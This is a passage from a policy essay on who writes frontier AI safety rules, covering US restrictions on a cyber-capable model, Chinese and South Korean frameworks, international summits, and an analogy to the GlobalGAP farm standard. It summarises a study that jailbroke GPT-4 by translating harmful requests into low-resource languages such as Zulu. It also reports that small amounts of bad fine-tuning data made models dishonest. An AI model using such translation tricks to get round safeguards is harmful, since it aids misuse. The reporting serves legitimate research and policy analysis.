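Restrictions on one developer's models could benefit its competitors. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI was offering the Commission a cyber model in May, while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for Mythos. OpenAI has since given cyber models to ENISA and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. That business went to another leading developer, but Mistral also attracted customers who could not get American cyber models. Gomez of Cohere called the June order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would not use this kind of leverage.

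A smaller lab that built a model as strong as Mythos might find it much harder to release. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, and testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. The government still stopped the release within days. A smaller lab might not have had an older model to fall back on, as Anthropic did, or the staff and contacts to negotiate with several government departments at once.

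### Who should be protected first

The argument for restricting access is that defenders need time to repair flaws. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals could have started looking for flaws on the same day as banks. A criminal needs only one usable flaw, while a bank has to find and repair as many as it can and install the fixes without breaking anything. Anthropic also said in early June that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release such abilities safely to the public. If that was also true in April, somebody had to choose a small group to receive the model or withhold it from everyone.

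Critics of restriction object to companies choosing who gets access. Reddie warns that companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technology, though their commercial interests may differ from the public's. Counting the people an attack could affect is a sensible way to choose global software suppliers, but it could leave out whole countries. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so a flaw in its national systems could be disastrous there while affecting far fewer than 100 million people.

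Having the American government make the choice gives it public authority, but that government is no more answerable to Estonians than Anthropic is. Officials also did not explain how they had compiled the June list, so even an American company left off it would have struggled to challenge the decision.

Anthropic and its partners could answer part of the objection by sharing their findings more widely. A European bank warned of a serious flaw in its payment software could switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks until a repair was ready, even without access to Mythos. Any warning could leak, so the partners would have to limit who received the details, but sharing warnings would still help more organisations than giving the model to a few.

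### Open-weight models with similar abilities

Anthropic's tests suggest that foreigners could still get most of what was in Amazon's report despite the June order. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic wanted its own model back on sale, so it had an interest in this result. The comparison also covered only a few simple flaws, so it does not show that Kimi can match Mythos on a difficult attack.

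Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the order with American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s. Those limits failed because encryption software became freely available around the world. Anthropic has more control because Mythos runs on servers where it can cut off a user's access, and a model this large normally needs data-centre hardware. But the article notes that open models keep improving and often need less hardware. A hostile government could also afford data-centre hardware.

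Once anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos, restricting Mythos will do little to keep its abilities from attackers. The objection to Anthropic or Washington choosing who gets protection will also weaken, because ENISA or the Estonian government could run the open model without permission from either. But attackers would get the open model on the same day, and a country that had waited for it would have missed the months of preparation that Glasswing gave its partners.

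## Countries that write their own rules and countries that do not

Kimi and GLM, two of the best-known families of open-weight models, come from China. China also has laboratories that test AI models, a state committee that writes standards for them, and several safety frameworks of its own. South Korea has a few labs and has had a law on AI in force since January 2026. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models. They use systems from abroad and rely on others to decide which dangers to test for and to run the tests.

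### China's frameworks

Chinese institutions have published three main documents on AI safety, none of which is a law.

| | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | AI Safety Commitments | AI Safety Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise | An industry alliance | A national standards committee, guided by the internet regulator |
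| First version | July 2025 | December 2024 | September 2024 |
| Latest version | July 2026 | July 2025 | September 2026 |
| Whom it addresses | Developers of frontier models | Companies that sign it | Developers, businesses that use AI, and the public |

The Shanghai framework is closest to the American templates. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and large-scale persuasion. For each danger, it sets red lines, which are outcomes a developer must not allow, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards. Test results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels work much the same way.

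The resemblance is intentional. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's latest test report, cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduces the idea of frontier risk. Its list of seven risk areas is longer than most American lists, though, and includes persuasion, self-replication and collusion between AI agents.

Liu and colleagues tested eight Chinese and five American models. In one exercise, AI agents had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. They quickly solved easy and moderately hard tasks but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. In another experiment, models became dishonest about unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of their new training data was bad. The tests ended in January 2026, before Mythos appeared, so the cyber result is out of date.

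China can therefore produce its own evidence about American models, and more than one institution now does this work. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests for the first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The industry commitments resemble the ones companies made at Seoul. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the first version. IThome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that the July 2025 version added promises to cooperate internationally and to guard against frontier risks. A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, planned to have the signatories disclose what they had done and to run tests.

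At the end of 2025, however, METR's list of companies with their own frontier safety frameworks included no Chinese developer. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework.

### Rules for weights that anyone can download

In November 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.AI, published a framework written with Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from a gap in the Shanghai framework. Many of its procedures assume that a developer can control who uses a model, monitor how they use it and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. A developer can no longer do any of these things once it publishes the weights.

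They recommend a different order of work for these models:

1. The developer attacks its own model before release. It strips out the safeguards and trains the model further on dangerous tasks, as a well-equipped criminal or government might, and then tests the result.
2. It compares that result with what people can already do using existing tools and models.
3. It puts the model in a zone. A green model can go out in full. A yellow one needs a restricted or gradual release, for example to approved researchers first. A red one stays unpublished.
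4. It re-tests whenever it makes a material change, such as new training data or new tools for the model to use.

A model that is acceptable to run on a company's own servers may be too dangerous to release with open weights, because the developer has to account for the abilities that other people can bring out of it. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. They would require little of a model well below the frontier, which protects smaller labs much as METR's template for less capable models does. They also warn that many small increases in risk can add up.

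Their most unusual idea is that whether a release is acceptable depends partly on how well the society receiving the model can withstand the harm, for instance through good cybersecurity, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or public education about misinformation. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in some countries but not others.

The proposal by Tse and colleagues considers a society's resilience, which American frameworks mostly leave out, but it is hard to apply. A model published on a public website is available in Singapore and Malawi on the same day. If the developer judges risk by the least protected country, it may never publish a strong model, but if it judges by its own country, it overlooks the risk to others. Tse and colleagues do not say which society a developer should use, or how a company in Beijing would measure resilience in Malawi.

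The document's example of good practice is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, a wider group then got access, and Z.AI published the weights last. Mistral released Large 4 in a similar way two months later. Z.AI co-wrote the document, so it was in effect assessing its own release, and the document recommends steps to developers in general without committing Z.AI to take them. It also omits loss of control from its list of risks, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights makes this danger worse. That is debatable, since nobody can switch off every copy of a published model.

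### What the Chinese state counts as a risk

The national framework is much broader. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, says 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading research labs were also involved in an earlier version. Chinese developers therefore have some say in the national text, although a regulator supervises the drafting.

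TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inside the technology, those from using it, and wider effects on society. Its preface raises the same concern as the leading American developers do, that AI systems may improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control.

OhmyNews lists several risks that American documents do not mention, including illegal content that threatens the state's ideology, "information cocoons" in which people see only what suits them, the loss of cultural diversity, and the strain AI puts on climate targets. Version 3.0 also names foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips, although American officials regard those controls as a safety measure.

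A country that writes its own rules can cover harms that foreign companies ignore. It can also present political control as safety. For example, China's rule against content that threatens official ideology protects the government more obviously than it protects Chinese users.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article, calls the framework's first version a "toolbox" that prepared for more detailed rules. Those rules now include a national standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025, according to a translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that officials are now drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents. Beijing relies on duties for developers, security assessments and outside testing.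 According to the same article, it has not proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, which Amodei wants.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told the outlet that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) fits that description. It includes catastrophic risks but puts crime, false information and failures of critical systems first, because those already cause harm. Its writers were all from Chinese institutions or the conference itself, but contributors came from more than a dozen countries and included SaferAI, the organisation that helped G42 write its framework.

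### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, puts safety duties on what it calls high-performance AI. America's International Trade Administration says the criteria include training with more than 10^26 operations, the use of state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the 10^26 figure as operations per second, a measure of computing speed, but the threshold is the total number of operations in the whole training run.

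A company with such a model has to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that the ministry's draft rules also required companies to manage incidents and report on their safety measures by set deadlines. Leading developers' frameworks include these steps too, but in South Korea a ministry receives the results.

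The South Korean ministry believed in September 2025 that no model in the world had reached the threshold for the AI Act's safety duties, the Asia Business Daily reported. By May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models that had, from OpenAI and xAI. If that list was complete, the duties applied only to American companies, and not to Naver or other Korean labs. The threshold is ten times the European one, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* describes this as part of a deliberately light approach.

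The law applies to foreign systems that affect Korean users or markets. A foreign company without an office in the country must also appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three tests, which ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives as:

- total yearly revenue above 1 trillion won (about $750 million);
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $7.5 million);
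- at least a million daily users in Korea.

The second test is low enough to cover some smaller labs. Alder, the invented lab with $40 million in revenue, would need a representative if most of that revenue came from AI services, but its model is too small for the safety duties. Birch, with $80 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations, could also face the safety duties, because those have no revenue test. California would not require either lab to write a framework.

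The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $22,500), and AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says — and Why It Matters Outside Korea* reports that the government has delayed them until January 2027. The ministry can already inspect companies and order them to suspend an unsafe service, which would worry a large developer far more than the fine.

Many of the law's ideas came from abroad. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the law follows the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law in regulating by level of risk. The 10^26 figure appeared in an American executive order in October 2023 and then in California's SB 1047. But Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* traces two of the three tests in the representative rule to Korea's own privacy law.

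South Korean officials called the safety duties a world first, although similar European ones had applied since August 2025. A deputy minister, Kim Kyeong-man, played down the claim, saying the ministry was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus" (Asia News Network, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). A country that legislates from an existing consensus saves years of work, but it also adopts the thresholds and definitions of those who formed that consensus.

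Korea did make choices of its own. A separate part of the law covers AI in ten high-impact areas, including health care, hiring, loans and education, whatever the size of the model. Providers in these areas must explain how their systems reach decisions, keep records and have people supervise the systems. OhmyNews reports that companies had asked the ministry only about ten times whether a system was high-impact, so this part of the law has had little use so far.

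Foreign industry tried to influence the details. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, objected to the draft rules on transparency, impact assessments and the process for deciding which systems count as high-impact. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, argued that a foreign company should face stricter oversight only if its system is high-impact, regardless of its revenue. Alder would then not need a representative for a harmless product. Companies without a Korean office or a law firm in Seoul would have found it harder to make such arguments.

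### Delhi and Geneva

Countries without a frontier developer can try to influence the rules at international meetings. The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on dangerous frontier models. The 2025 summit in Paris gave more attention to investment and innovation (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*). India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and made wider access to AI its main theme.

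Safety remained on the programme. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records one session there, with speakers from the OECD, the World Bank, Singapore, Malaysia and several nonprofits. No African government was on the panel. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, wanted companies to disclose more and report incidents. He said 25 organisations in nine countries had reported under a code of conduct that began with the G7.

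Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said developing countries often become passive recipients of systems built under different conditions and with different tolerance for risk. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, spoke about online fraud and deepfakes, and about a safety network his country had started among Southeast Asian governments. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to the Airbus A380, because someone had to measure the plane's turbulence before airports could know how far behind it another plane could safely fly.

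More than eighty countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It was voluntary and dealt mostly with access, skills and the uses of AI, though safety was one of its themes. India also announced voluntary commitments by American and Indian developers to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to do more testing across languages and cultures. The testing commitment addresses a real complaint, but no regulator can enforce it.

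In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) writes that the Dialogue's safety session was about making national frameworks compatible and took the meaning of "safety" for granted. A delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about risk is concentrated in the same places as the computing equipment.

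Some figures support the minister's point. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6% of the American total. But they warn against treating poorer countries as one bloc. India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates have the money or the market to bargain, while many island states depend on model laws drafted by international organisations. Cai and Guan conclude that the ability to test a model or regulate a purchase matters more than a place in international negotiations.

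The Dialogue was a forum for discussion and could not make binding rules. Its formal result is a summary by the co-chairs. A UN scientific panel also presented a preliminary report in Geneva. Tse and colleagues cite the report's call for shared risk thresholds, which would suit the leading developers' approach. Orembo cites its finding that AI risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries, which have less equipment and depend on foreign technology.

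China wants the UN to have the main role in AI governance. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Many developing countries agree, since they have votes at the UN. But countries such as Pakistan and South Africa did not write the Chinese frameworks either, so moving from American rules to Chinese ones would still mean taking their standards from someone else.

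### The harms that frameworks leave out

Pakistan's complaint was about who writes the rules. Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa who also works on Kenya's AI policy, is at least as concerned with what the rules cover. Frontier frameworks deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, all of which depend on what a model is able to do. Many of the harms she sees in Africa depend on how an institution uses a system:

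- a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers;
- a welfare system with no way to appeal;
- a digital identity scheme that people cannot realistically refuse;
- a medical translation tool that nobody tested in the patient's language.

A model could pass every test in Anthropic's framework and still be part of all four. For example, a street trader may be refused a loan because she has no payslips. Testing whether the model can help someone make biological weapons would not reveal this problem, and making the model less capable would not fix it.

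Orembo also argues that safety rules assume strong institutions. A published risk report helps people if journalists read it, a regulator can act on it and a court will hear a complaint, but it may change nothing where those institutions are weak.

Defenders can reply that the frameworks were never meant to cover uses such as credit scoring. Many credit-scoring systems are simple statistical programs built without any frontier developer, and banking or data protection law suits them better. Europe's code of practice left discrimination out of its mandatory risks for a similar reason. A country can regulate both, as South Korea does with one set of duties for very powerful models and another for systems used in loans and hiring.

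The reply is right about the division of labour, but that division works only where the second set of rules exists. The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses, or for controlling how systems are deployed. Countries outside the 24 may well have less in place. If their governments hear "AI safety" used only for frontier risks, there may be no official responsible for the loan applicant's problem.

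### Safeguards that work worse in some languages

The two kinds of risk overlap in language. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests using mostly English examples, and the model may then fail to refuse them in a language that was rare in the training data.

Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University measured this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (October 2023). They took 520 harmful requests from a public test set, translated them with Google Translate, and gave them to GPT-4. They then translated the answers back into English and judged whether the model had given real help.

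| Language | Share of harmful requests GPT-4 helped with |
|---|---|
| English | Less than 1% |
| Zulu | 53% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% |
| Hmong | 29% |
| Guarani | 16% |
| At least one of the four languages other than English | 79% |

The last row represents an attacker who tries each of the four languages until one works. This method worked on 11% of the requests with four widely used languages, including Hindi and Italian, and on 22% with four in between, such as Bengali and Ukrainian.

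Those figures describe a model from 2023, and developers have since put much more work into safeguards, so current models may fail less often. But in 2025, a joint test of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, found that how well the safeguards worked still varied with the language and the kind of harm. Singapore's AI safety institute led the test, and Kenya was one of the participants.

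The Brown study measured whether a model would help someone do harm, not whether a Zulu speaker with an ordinary question gets a worse answer, though that may matter to many more people. Orembo reports that the UN panel gave examples of this second failure, in which translation systems turned the word for "antibiotics" into "insecticides."

Weak safeguards in Zulu also endanger people who do not speak the language. The researchers got past them without speaking Zulu, and a criminal in London could do the same. Leading developers therefore have a reason to test in less-served languages even if they care only about catastrophic misuse.

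### What free tests are worth

The strongest reply to the critics is that the worst dangers cross borders. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread beyond the developer's country. When Anthropic or OpenAI tests a model for biological misuse, people in Kenya get some protection at no cost to the Kenyan government. A country with few hospital beds may even gain more from such a test than a rich one.

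Cyberattacks are a less speculative example. Wiaterek and colleagues describe the 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4% of the country's yearly output. Keeping stronger hacking tools from such gangs is clearly in Costa Rica's interest, even though its minister was right to complain in Geneva about who holds the evidence. Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that safety helps development because people adopt services they trust. They cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment system, whose security reassured its first users.

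If all this is right, a country without a frontier developer has little reason to write its own frontier framework. Suppose its ministry employs four AI specialists. They could spend a year drafting biological risk thresholds for models that nobody in the country trains, and add almost nothing to the tests that developers run in San Francisco. They could instead spend that year on work that nobody abroad is likely to do for them, such as testing a chatbot in patients' languages before the health service buys it, or checking a lender's scoring system for unfair refusals.

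Part of the complaint holds even for catastrophic risks. The free tests protect people only as far as the safeguards work in their languages. A country that relies on them also depends on somebody else's judgement of how much risk is acceptable, and on a foreign company or government to keep the model available. The American order of June 2026 showed that it could not take that availability for granted. Kenya may benefit from a test without seeing the full results or being able to ask for a different one.

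The push for compatible frameworks could set the wrong priorities and make matters worse if lenders, donors or trading partners judge a country's AI policy by how closely it resembles California's or Europe's. The four specialists would then have to write the biological thresholds, leaving the health service's chatbot untested.

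## Farm standards written by supermarkets

In 1996, eleven British and Dutch retailers began writing a common safety standard for the farms that supplied their fruit and vegetables. They called it EurepGAP (renamed GlobalGAP in 2007). No law required farms to follow it, but within ten years thousands of Kenyan smallholders had to meet it or lose their best customers.

Like the frontier safety frameworks, GlobalGAP is a private safety standard that powerful firms wrote and much weaker ones had to deal with. Because it is older, researchers have had two decades to count the small producers who dropped out, find out what became of them and see whether outside help lasted, while nobody has comparable figures for AI.

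### How a voluntary standard became a condition of sale

Britain's Food Safety Act of 1990 required food retailers to show "due diligence" in making sure their food was safe. Supermarkets responded by writing their own codes for growers. *Impact of EurepGAP on small-scale vegetable growers in Kenya* (Graffham, Karehu and MacGregor, 2007) reports that the retailers wanted a single standard partly as evidence for a legal defence. Large European growers also liked the idea, because they were struggling to meet several incompatible codes for the same crop.

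An auditor visits the farm and checks it against a long list of "control points", which run from the choice of seed to delivery at the farm gate. The farm has to meet every "major must". It also has to meet 95% of the "minor musts" on the day and the rest within a month. A third group is only advice. A Kenyan smallholder typically had to build a field toilet and a pesticide store, mark out each plot, and keep records that would let a buyer trace a bag of beans back to the field.

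The version of EurepGAP that Kenyan growers faced came out in September 2003 and became mandatory for suppliers in January 2004. Retailers could insist on it because about thirty of them controlled 85% of fresh produce sales in the European Union, according to Graffham and colleagues. *Private sector food safety standards* (Prevost, 2008) explains that codes like EurepGAP are not legally mandatory, but importers buy only from exporters who meet them. The exporters then passed the demand on to their growers.

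These standards constrained a country less if it had other customers. Zambia could not profitably supply Europe's wholesale markets, so it relied on supermarkets that required EurepGAP as a minimum, according to *Impact of EurepGAP on small-scale vegetable growers in Zambia*. *Impact of EurepGAP on small-scale vegetable growers in Uganda* reports that Uganda could either pay for compliance or keep selling through supply chains that did not end in a supermarket. Kenya's exporters sold to supermarkets but also to European wholesalers, South Africa and the Middle East.

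### Kenyan growers who dropped out

Between May and October 2006, Graffham and colleagues surveyed 11 of Kenya's 18 major vegetable exporters, including the four that handled 80% of the country's produce exports to the EU. When these companies began trying to certify their growers in 2003, they worked with 9,342 smallholders. By mid-2006, 60% of them had withdrawn from the certification schemes or lost their place with the exporter.

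The main reason was money rather than skill. Setting up the system cost at least £1,183 per grower, of which farmers paid 36%, exporters 44% and donors 20%. Running it cost another £760 a year, and exporters paid 86% of that. Most growers made about £200 a year from exports. Graffham and colleagues calculated that paying more than a quarter of the running costs, or £190 a year, would wipe out the average farmer's margin.

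Small exporters struggled as well. The two schemes that worked efficiently belonged to Kenya's largest exporters, while every failed or failing scheme belonged to a smaller company. A grower's chances under the standard therefore depended partly on the size of the company that bought the beans.

The 60% figure has no comparison group. Exporters might have stopped working with some of these growers anyway, for example because the growers had not repaid loans or had sold their crop to someone else. Exporters also decided whom to keep. If they kept the best-organised farmers, the higher yields the study found among certified growers may be due more to the farmers themselves than to the standard.

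A second survey, *Small-scale farmers who withdraw from GlobalGAP* (Graffham, Cooper and colleagues, 2007), reports on interviews with 102 smallholders who had either let a certificate lapse or given up before getting one. Only 45% had ever earned a certificate, and all of them left the scheme within one to three years.

After leaving the scheme, 83% of the growers still sold export crops, often through brokers. One group was selling snow peas through brokers to the exporter that had dropped it. But the share of French bean growers who got more than 30 shillings a kilo fell from 54% in the scheme to 20% afterwards. The number of growers who hired farm workers also fell, from 92 to 34, so workers who had never held a certificate bore some of the loss.

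*Costs and benefits of GLOBAPGAP compliance for smallholders*, a summary by the British research institutes IIED and NRI, found that nobody paid a premium for certified produce. Some growers complained that exporters paid their uncertified neighbours the same price. Certification still mattered because the best-paying exporters preferred to deal with certified growers.

The second survey compares each grower with his or her own past, which avoids comparing richer farmers with poorer ones. But it cannot show what caused the fall in income. A grower might have lost the buyer because the certificate lapsed, or let the certificate lapse because the buyer had already gone, which the researchers thought more likely. They also found growers with the help of three large exporters. Those who had left the trade completely would have been harder to find, so the true share still exporting may be lower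 than 83%.

### Incomes of growers who complied

*What Impact Are EU Supermarket Standards Having* (Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel, 2007) tracked the production of 439 randomly sampled small vegetable exporters in five Kenyan districts through the 2005–06 season. About a third had begun to adopt the standard, but only 17% had a certificate.

Compliance cost each member of a certified group about 37,000 shillings (roughly $510), or about 30% of an adopter's yearly income from crops. Most of the money went on buildings and equipment that the farmer needed before the first audit.

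Adopters earned more from export vegetables than other growers, but they had also started with more schooling, more farm machinery, better access to credit and more training. A simple comparison of incomes would mix the effects of these advantages with the effect of the standard. The economists tried to remove this selection effect in two steps. They first estimated how likely each household was to adopt, given its education, wealth, labour and access to services. They then estimated the effect of adoption on income, holding several household characteristics constant and using the first step to calculate a correction for differences they could not observe.

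After these adjustments, adoption still raised net income from export vegetables by 5,271 shillings, or about $73, a season. The correction made no significant difference, which suggests that hidden differences between the two groups did not explain the result. This is not conclusive, because the method depends on the first step accurately describing why people adopt. A grower's ambition, or an exporter's private opinion of who was reliable, could affect both adoption and income without appearing in the data.

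The return on the investment depended on the number of harvests a year. In *Food-safety standards*, Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel calculated that a farmer who paid every cost and planted three export crops a year would earn a return of 33% over five years, well above the 12% that Kenyan banks charged for loans. With only two crops a year, the same farmer would lose a little money. If exporters or donors paid for audits, training and tests, even a farmer with two crops would earn a return of at least 30%.

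This is more hopeful than the conclusion of Graffham and colleagues, who found that smallholders could not comply without outside support. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Asfaw and colleagues put exporters' and donors' contribution at about 8,390 shillings (£60) per grower. The exporters who spoke to Graffham and colleagues put their own share of the running costs at about £656 per grower each year, more than ten times as much, probably because they included the staff who managed the schemes. If the exporters were right, a farmer who had to replace their support would face a far larger bill than the calculation of returns allows for.

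In Madagascar, the results were clearly better for small farms. Minten, Randrianarison and Swinnen studied a scheme in which almost 10,000 smallholders, many on tiny plots, grew vegetables under contract for European supermarkets. The exporting company gave them a lot of help and supervision. According to Asfaw and colleagues' summary of the findings, the farmers had higher welfare, steadier incomes and shorter lean periods, when families run short of food.

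Selection is a problem here too, since the households that obtained contracts may have been better off or more capable from the start. The study also measured the value of a contract with assistance, not of a certificate alone. Still, very small farms can evidently meet strict standards when a buyer finds it worthwhile to help them. *Export Vegetable Production in Kenya under the EurepGAP Standard*, by Mausch, Mithöfer and colleagues, found that larger farms were not generally more efficient than smallholders who had adopted the standard, so the growers who dropped out were not necessarily bad at farming.

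The standard also achieved some of what a safety standard should. Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel (2010), in *Agrifood supply chain, private-sector standards, and farmers' health*, found that adopters had 70% less acute illness than comparable non-adopters. They had learned to store pesticides away from the house and to wear protective clothing. Better-educated farmers might have been more careful anyway, so the standard may not explain the whole difference. But 70% of the growers in the survey of dropouts named better hygiene as an advantage, and 68% said they had been better off in the scheme, though they objected to it mostly because of the cost.

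### Saint Vincent's complaint at the World Trade Organization

In June 2005, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean country that sold bananas to British supermarkets, complained about EurepGAP at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It raised the complaint in the committee that oversees the agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) measures, which are rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. The agreement requires governments to base these rules on science and to restrict trade no more than necessary. Saint Vincent said the supermarkets' requirements were tougher than governments' and argued that government rules should apply. Jamaica, Peru, Ecuador and Argentina supported it (WTO, 2005).

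The European Union replied that it could not intervene because the retailers said they were responding to consumer demand. It suggested that countries raise their concerns directly with the private organisations.

Saint Vincent's side could cite Article 13 of the agreement, which requires governments to take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them" to make non-governmental bodies comply. But the WTO (2008) noted that the agreement does not specify how governments should do this. A government that had merely asked its supermarkets to comply, and been refused, could argue that it had done enough.

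In March 2011, WTO members agreed on five actions to deal with private standards, the first being to define them. China and New Zealand led the work. They proposed, in essence, defining a private standard as a written requirement or condition on food safety or animal or plant health that a non-governmental entity applies and that firms might use in commercial transactions.

Most members accepted this definition, according to The Fish Site's *timeout on trade talks and global negotiations stall*, but several developed countries refused. They feared it would imply that the SPS agreement covered private standards, and they objected in particular to the words "requirements" and "non-governmental entity". Article 13 uses the second term for the bodies that governments must try to influence, so accepting the definition would have made it easier to hold a government responsible for its country's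 supermarkets. A note saying that the definition did not affect anyone's legal rights did not reassure them. In March 2015, nearly ten years after the complaint, the members agreed to a "cooling off" period. Du (2018) still described private standards as a recurrent issue in the WTO's committees.

A country can bring a WTO case against another government but not against a retailer such as Tesco. Unless Saint Vincent could show that European governments were responsible for what their shops demanded, it could only keep raising the subject, bargain with the retailers or help its farmers comply. According to the WTO (2007), the EU said members should focus on the costs of compliance and on ways to deal with them, such as aid to suppliers. Such aid would make the standard cheaper to follow but would not give Saint Vincent any say in what the standard required.

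### Group certificates and recognised national schemes

Group certification reduced the cost for small farms more than anything else did. The growers form an organisation that takes legal responsibility for all of them and inspects every farm once a year. An outside auditor checks the organisation and visits only a sample of the farms, usually the square root of the total, so 10 farms in a group of 100.

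Graffham and colleagues compared the full cost per grower of three ways of doing this.

| Route to a certificate | Cost to set up | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each farm certified alone | £8,628 | £5,666 |
| Group certificate, leading exporter's scheme | £1,819 | £1,319 |
| One exporter's experiment, which certified a group under the rules for a single farm | £577 | £140 |

A group certificate appears to save nearly 80%, but some of the difference reflects farm size, because the farms with individual certificates were much larger, at around ten hectares. The experiment cost even less, but the researchers found serious flaws in the exporter's control of it, and the retailers were moving towards stricter control at the time.

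From September 2005, a group of farmers seeking certification had to meet 85 extra control points on management and write several manuals, which few smallholders could do without an exporter's help. Every member could also lose the certificate if one of the sampled farms had a serious failure.

Kenya, Chile, Mexico and China each developed a national scheme modelled on EurepGAP. EurepGAP's owners compared these schemes with their own, a process they called benchmarking. If they judged a scheme equivalent, farmers could use it to get a certificate that European retailers would accept. Benchmarking was still under way for some of these schemes in late 2006.

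Recognition let Kenya explain the requirements in terms that suited a half-hectare farm, and it gave Kenyan exporters and officials their own text to improve. It gave them much less control over how strict the standard was, because KenyaGAP had to match the retailers' requirements to count as equivalent. A grower would still need the toilet, the pesticide store and the records.

### What happened when the support ended

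Donors paid mostly for training, laboratory tests and certificates. The smaller exporters depended on donors for 40–100% of the cost of setting up a scheme, and some admitted they did not know how to keep it running once the donors left.

A case study in Graffham and colleagues' later survey describes an organisation that a major donor programme had helped to establish. The organisation spent about 6 million shillings, or £43,000, on collection centres, offices and training so that its farmers could get certificates. The farmers had a supply contract with one of the larger exporters, but they complained that the company also bought from farms that had done none of this work. They eventually dropped out and began looking for buyers outside the EU.

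The donors had funded the part of the system that was easiest to fund, such as collection centres that only had to be built once, but the farmers needed a buyer every season. Subsidies may also have drawn in farmers who could never have afforded the yearly costs. Graffham and colleagues suggest that some farmers joined along with their neighbours and left when they saw the bills.

Growers also dropped out for reasons other than lost funding. In the survey of dropouts, the most common reason growers gave for leaving was a failed audit, which 20% mentioned, and 9% said their trainers had moved elsewhere. Growers who left kept some of the benefits. They still had their pesticide stores and toilets, and those in the case studies said they intended to keep using the safer methods.

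Asfaw and colleagues doubt that subsidising certificates is always the best use of aid. Large farms employ many labourers who are poorer than the smallholders the aid is meant for. Buyers may also capture part of a subsidy by paying less for the crop.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A pesticide store and an uplift trial both have largely fixed costs, but the burden was much heavier for the farmers than it would be for an AI lab. Compliance cost the farmers about 30% of a year's crop income, whereas the minimum tests under Europe's code of practice would add less than 2% to the computing cost of a model just large enough to need them. Even if the full cost were several times that amount, it would be a smaller share of the lab's budget than compliance was of the farmers' crop income.

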